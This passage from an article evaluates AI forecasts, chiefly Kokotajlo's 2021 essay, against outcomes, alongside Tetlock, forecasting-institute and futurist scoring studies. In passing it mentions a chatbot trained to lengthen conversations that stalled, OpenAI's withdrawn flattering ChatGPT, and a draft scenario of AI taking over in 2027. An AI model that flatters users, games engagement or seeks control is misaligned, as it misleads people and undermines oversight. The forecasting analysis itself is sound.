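| Companies train language models to be chatbots, which are fun but erratic | 2022 | ChatGPT came out that November |
| The United States and China fight over chips, with export controls | 2024 | American controls came in late 2022 |
| New factories ease the chip shortage | 2024 | The shortage got worse |
| AI plays Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, as well as experts | 2025 | A program called Cicero played at a high level in 2022 |
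| Models work for longer, in organised groups, before answering | 2025 | Borne out |
| AI assistants do serious work, and hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots | 2026 | Borne out, and the users came sooner |
| Political campaigns widely use AI trained to shift opinions | 2024 | No known case on that scale |
| The internet splits into territories with their own censorship and propaganda | 2026 | Not borne out in the West |

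Kokotajlo reasoned about the technology one step at a time. A model that predicts text well can learn to hold a conversation. It can then write notes to itself to work towards a better answer, and several copies can divide up a task and check each other's work. He called these groups of models "bureaucracies", and people now call them agents. When Collier (2026) interviewed him for *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, he said that he had worked through the implications of technology that already existed, and that he had been somewhat lucky with the exact years.

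He also came close to predicting some of the harms. He described people who treated chatbots as friends, and a company that trained its chatbot to lengthen conversations and then had to correct it for stalling. The second case is fairly similar to the flattering version of ChatGPT that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. But he assumed such problems would be obvious and easy to fix, and did not foresee the lawsuits over suicides.

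He was most wrong about propaganda. In the essay, Russia uses language models to produce far more propaganda, and political campaigns train models on polls that measure which content changes people's minds. By 2026 most people stay in one of four online territories, run by the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin. A "Christian Coalition" founded by Mormons has its own email, social network and payment system. China's internet was already separate in 2021, and Russia blocked Facebook and Twitter in 2022 because of its war on Ukraine, not because of AI.

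The technical half of Kokotajlo's forecast held up better than the social half, because the trend in technology continued while the political trend he had extended reversed. The experiments published in 2025 found that extra training does make a chatbot more persuasive, much as he had supposed, but the technique did not come into widespread use. Kokotajlo told Collier that in 2021 many technology companies seemed to be on the left and to be steering public debate through moderation. He had expected that to continue and to provoke a backlash. Instead, moderation became unfashionable, and some of the companies moved towards Donald Trump.

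### How well the essay scores

In 2026, Kokotajlo judged that the story had come closer to reality than he had expected. On propaganda he said, "I basically missed this", but he was not sure how badly, because the people who run fake accounts don't publish their results. He agreed that he had overestimated how quickly companies could build chip factories, and regretted not roughly calculating whether anyone would pay for AI that plays video games with its user. He also gave himself credit for predicting that there would be no self-driving cars in 2023. That was true of most places that year, though it isn't true of the cities that have robotaxis today.

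Jonny Spicer, an outside reader, scored the forecast's first three years in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025). He divided them into 35 predictions and rated each for correctness from 0 to 2 and for difficulty from 1 (generally known) to 5 (no trend to go on). By his yearly figures, 19 predictions were fully right, 9 were ambiguous or partly right, and 7 were wrong (the total row in his summary contains an addition error). The share that were fully right fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 5 of 10 for 2023 and 7 of 16 for 2024.

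Spicer spent about an hour on this and relied mostly on intuition. Some of the predictions were as vague as "the hype is building". He thought the technical claims were generally more accurate than the social ones, and that Kokotajlo had tended to underestimate what AI would be able to do. Scott Alexander was much more generous in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, where he wrote "He got it all right" before listing exceptions. Alexander was presenting a new forecast that he and Kokotajlo had written together.

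Daniel Kokotajlo's "What 2026 Looks Like" is strong evidence that someone in 2021 could foresee chatbots and agents and roughly when they would arrive. It is weaker evidence that writing scenarios is a good way to forecast, because people remember this one for its success. If dozens of others had tried, one of them would probably have looked impressive by chance. The published story also leaves out its boldest part. Kokotajlo later explained that AI takes over the world in his unfinished draft of 2027.

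### What research on other forecasters found

The largest comparison is Tetlock's study of political experts, described in Dan Gardner and Tetlock's *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Cato Unbound, 2011). About 280 economists, political scientists, journalists and others made some 28,000 predictions over many years. The average expert was only slightly more accurate than random guessing. Simply predicting more of the same was slightly more accurate than the average expert, and formal statistical models did best.

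The better experts differed from the worse ones in how they thought, not in their political views, qualifications or access to secret information. Tetlock called one group hedgehogs because they applied one big idea to everything and often called things certain or impossible. The others, whom he called foxes, used many sources and changed their minds more easily. The foxes did modestly better than chance, and the hedgehogs did worse.

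People who predicted more of the existing kinds of abuse did well, and so did a simple "more of the same" rule, though that rule is weaker when the technology is changing quickly. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people, including specialists and "superforecasters" with excellent records, about threats to humanity. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions now have answers. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than either a rule that nothing would change or one that continued the current trend. The median of all their forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts.

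But they badly underestimated AI. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%. Across that question and three tests of language models, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%. General skill at forecasting did not make up for knowing less about AI. The early warnings in the tables often erred the other way, by expecting too much from society's response, and several wrongly assumed that an impressive demonstration would soon have large effects.

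### Scoring the futurists

Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin of the firm Arb Research scored the predictions that three science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, made in their non-fiction. They collected 475 files, about a third of the three writers' non-fiction, and rated each prediction for correctness and difficulty on the scale that Spicer later borrowed. Leech (2022) concluded in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* that the three "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

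Karnofsky, who had commissioned the work, published hit rates in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* for predictions that reached at least 30 years ahead, leaving out any that were ambiguous or near misses. Subtracting his figures for purely technological predictions from his totals gives the hit rate for the rest, which concerned how technology would affect the economy or culture.

| Writer | All predictions | Technology only | Effects on economy and culture |
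|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 44% | 73% | 32% |
| Clarke | 47% | 51% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 32% | 41% | 19% |

All three were better at predicting technology than at predicting its effects. Spicer noticed the same gap in Kokotajlo's essay, and it also appears among the capability forecasts about generative AI. Asimov's 73% comes from only 15 predictions, so the size of his gap is uncertain.

Dan Luu, a software engineer, was a much harsher grader. He graded the predictions of people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists as written, without credit for getting the general direction right. The best of those he could score, Patrick Dixon, was right 10% of the time. An article had credited the inventor Ray Kurzweil with 86% accuracy, but Luu got 7% for the same list of predictions. He blamed futurists' faith in one or two big ideas, shallow knowledge of the subjects, and failure to study their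 own mistakes.

Luu then looked at people outside the list who had done better. The programmer Steve Yegge scored about 50% on predictions about software. The economist Bryan Caplan reported winning all 23 of his bets, mostly by betting against other people's extreme claims. Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s had foreseen much of the internet's importance, though Luu found their memos too vague to score. Luu concluded that detailed knowledge of a field helps, whereas Tetlock had found that it adds little. Their findings may differ because Tetlock's experts predicted politics and the economy, where chance events matter a lot, while Yegge and Microsoft predicted whether a trend in their own industry would last. Luu also admitted that he had picked his successful forecasters from memory, which favours people who turned out to be right.

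Luu objected that Karnofsky's method overstates the futurists' accuracy because it doesn't count near misses as failures, and because Arb had marked some statements as right that only said something "may well" happen. If ambiguous predictions and near misses count as failures, Asimov's success rate falls from 44% to 35%, Clarke's from 47% to 40% and Heinlein's from 32% to 28%.

The same choices change the record of the AI warnings even more. Leaving out partial successes, as Karnofsky did, gives 22 right out of 26, or 85%. Counting them as failures gives 22 out of 41, or 54%. Requiring correct timing as well gives 7 out of 41, or 17%. None of these is the forecasters' true accuracy, and comparing two sets of forecasts means little unless the same rules apply to both.

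### How far the counts can be trusted

Some of the 41 forecasts share authors or sources, so they are not 41 separate pieces of evidence. Chesney and Citron made four, Brundage and colleagues made another four, and Citron's testimony repeated themes from her paper with Chesney. Miles Brundage also helped write OpenAI's assessment of GPT-2. Arntz and her colleagues started from Frey and Osborne's probabilities, and Brookings used Webb's scores. Kokotajlo's passage on Russian propaganda cites the report from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, so its agreement with that report is not independent evidence.

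Many of the forecasters also had something to sell or a cause to advance. Cylance sold antivirus software and Forrester sold advice, and both expected too much too soon. Deeptrace sold deepfake detection but was right three times out of three, probably because its staff had counted the videos and followed the software before forecasting. An interest in alarming people is a reason to check a forecast more carefully, but it doesn't prove the forecast wrong. Karnofsky had an interest too, since he was defending the idea of taking forecasts about AI seriously.

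Publicity is another source of distortion. Philip Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that for an expert who wants media attention, "the right strategy is not to be diffident" (*Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*). This helps explain why the tables contain so few cautious forecasts.

Sorting old forecasts by style can be biased, because the person sorting already knows which ones came true and many fit two categories. Brundage and colleagues argued that AI would make attacks cheaper, so their four forecasts are in the costs row, but they were also extrapolating what the technology could do. Moving those forecasts to the capability row would cut the costs row from 4 fully right out of 7 to 1 out of 3 and raise the capability row from 2 out of 8 to 5 out of 12, which would put capability slightly ahead. Forecasts that extended existing harms would be far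 ahead of both rows either way, with 12 out of 13 fully right.
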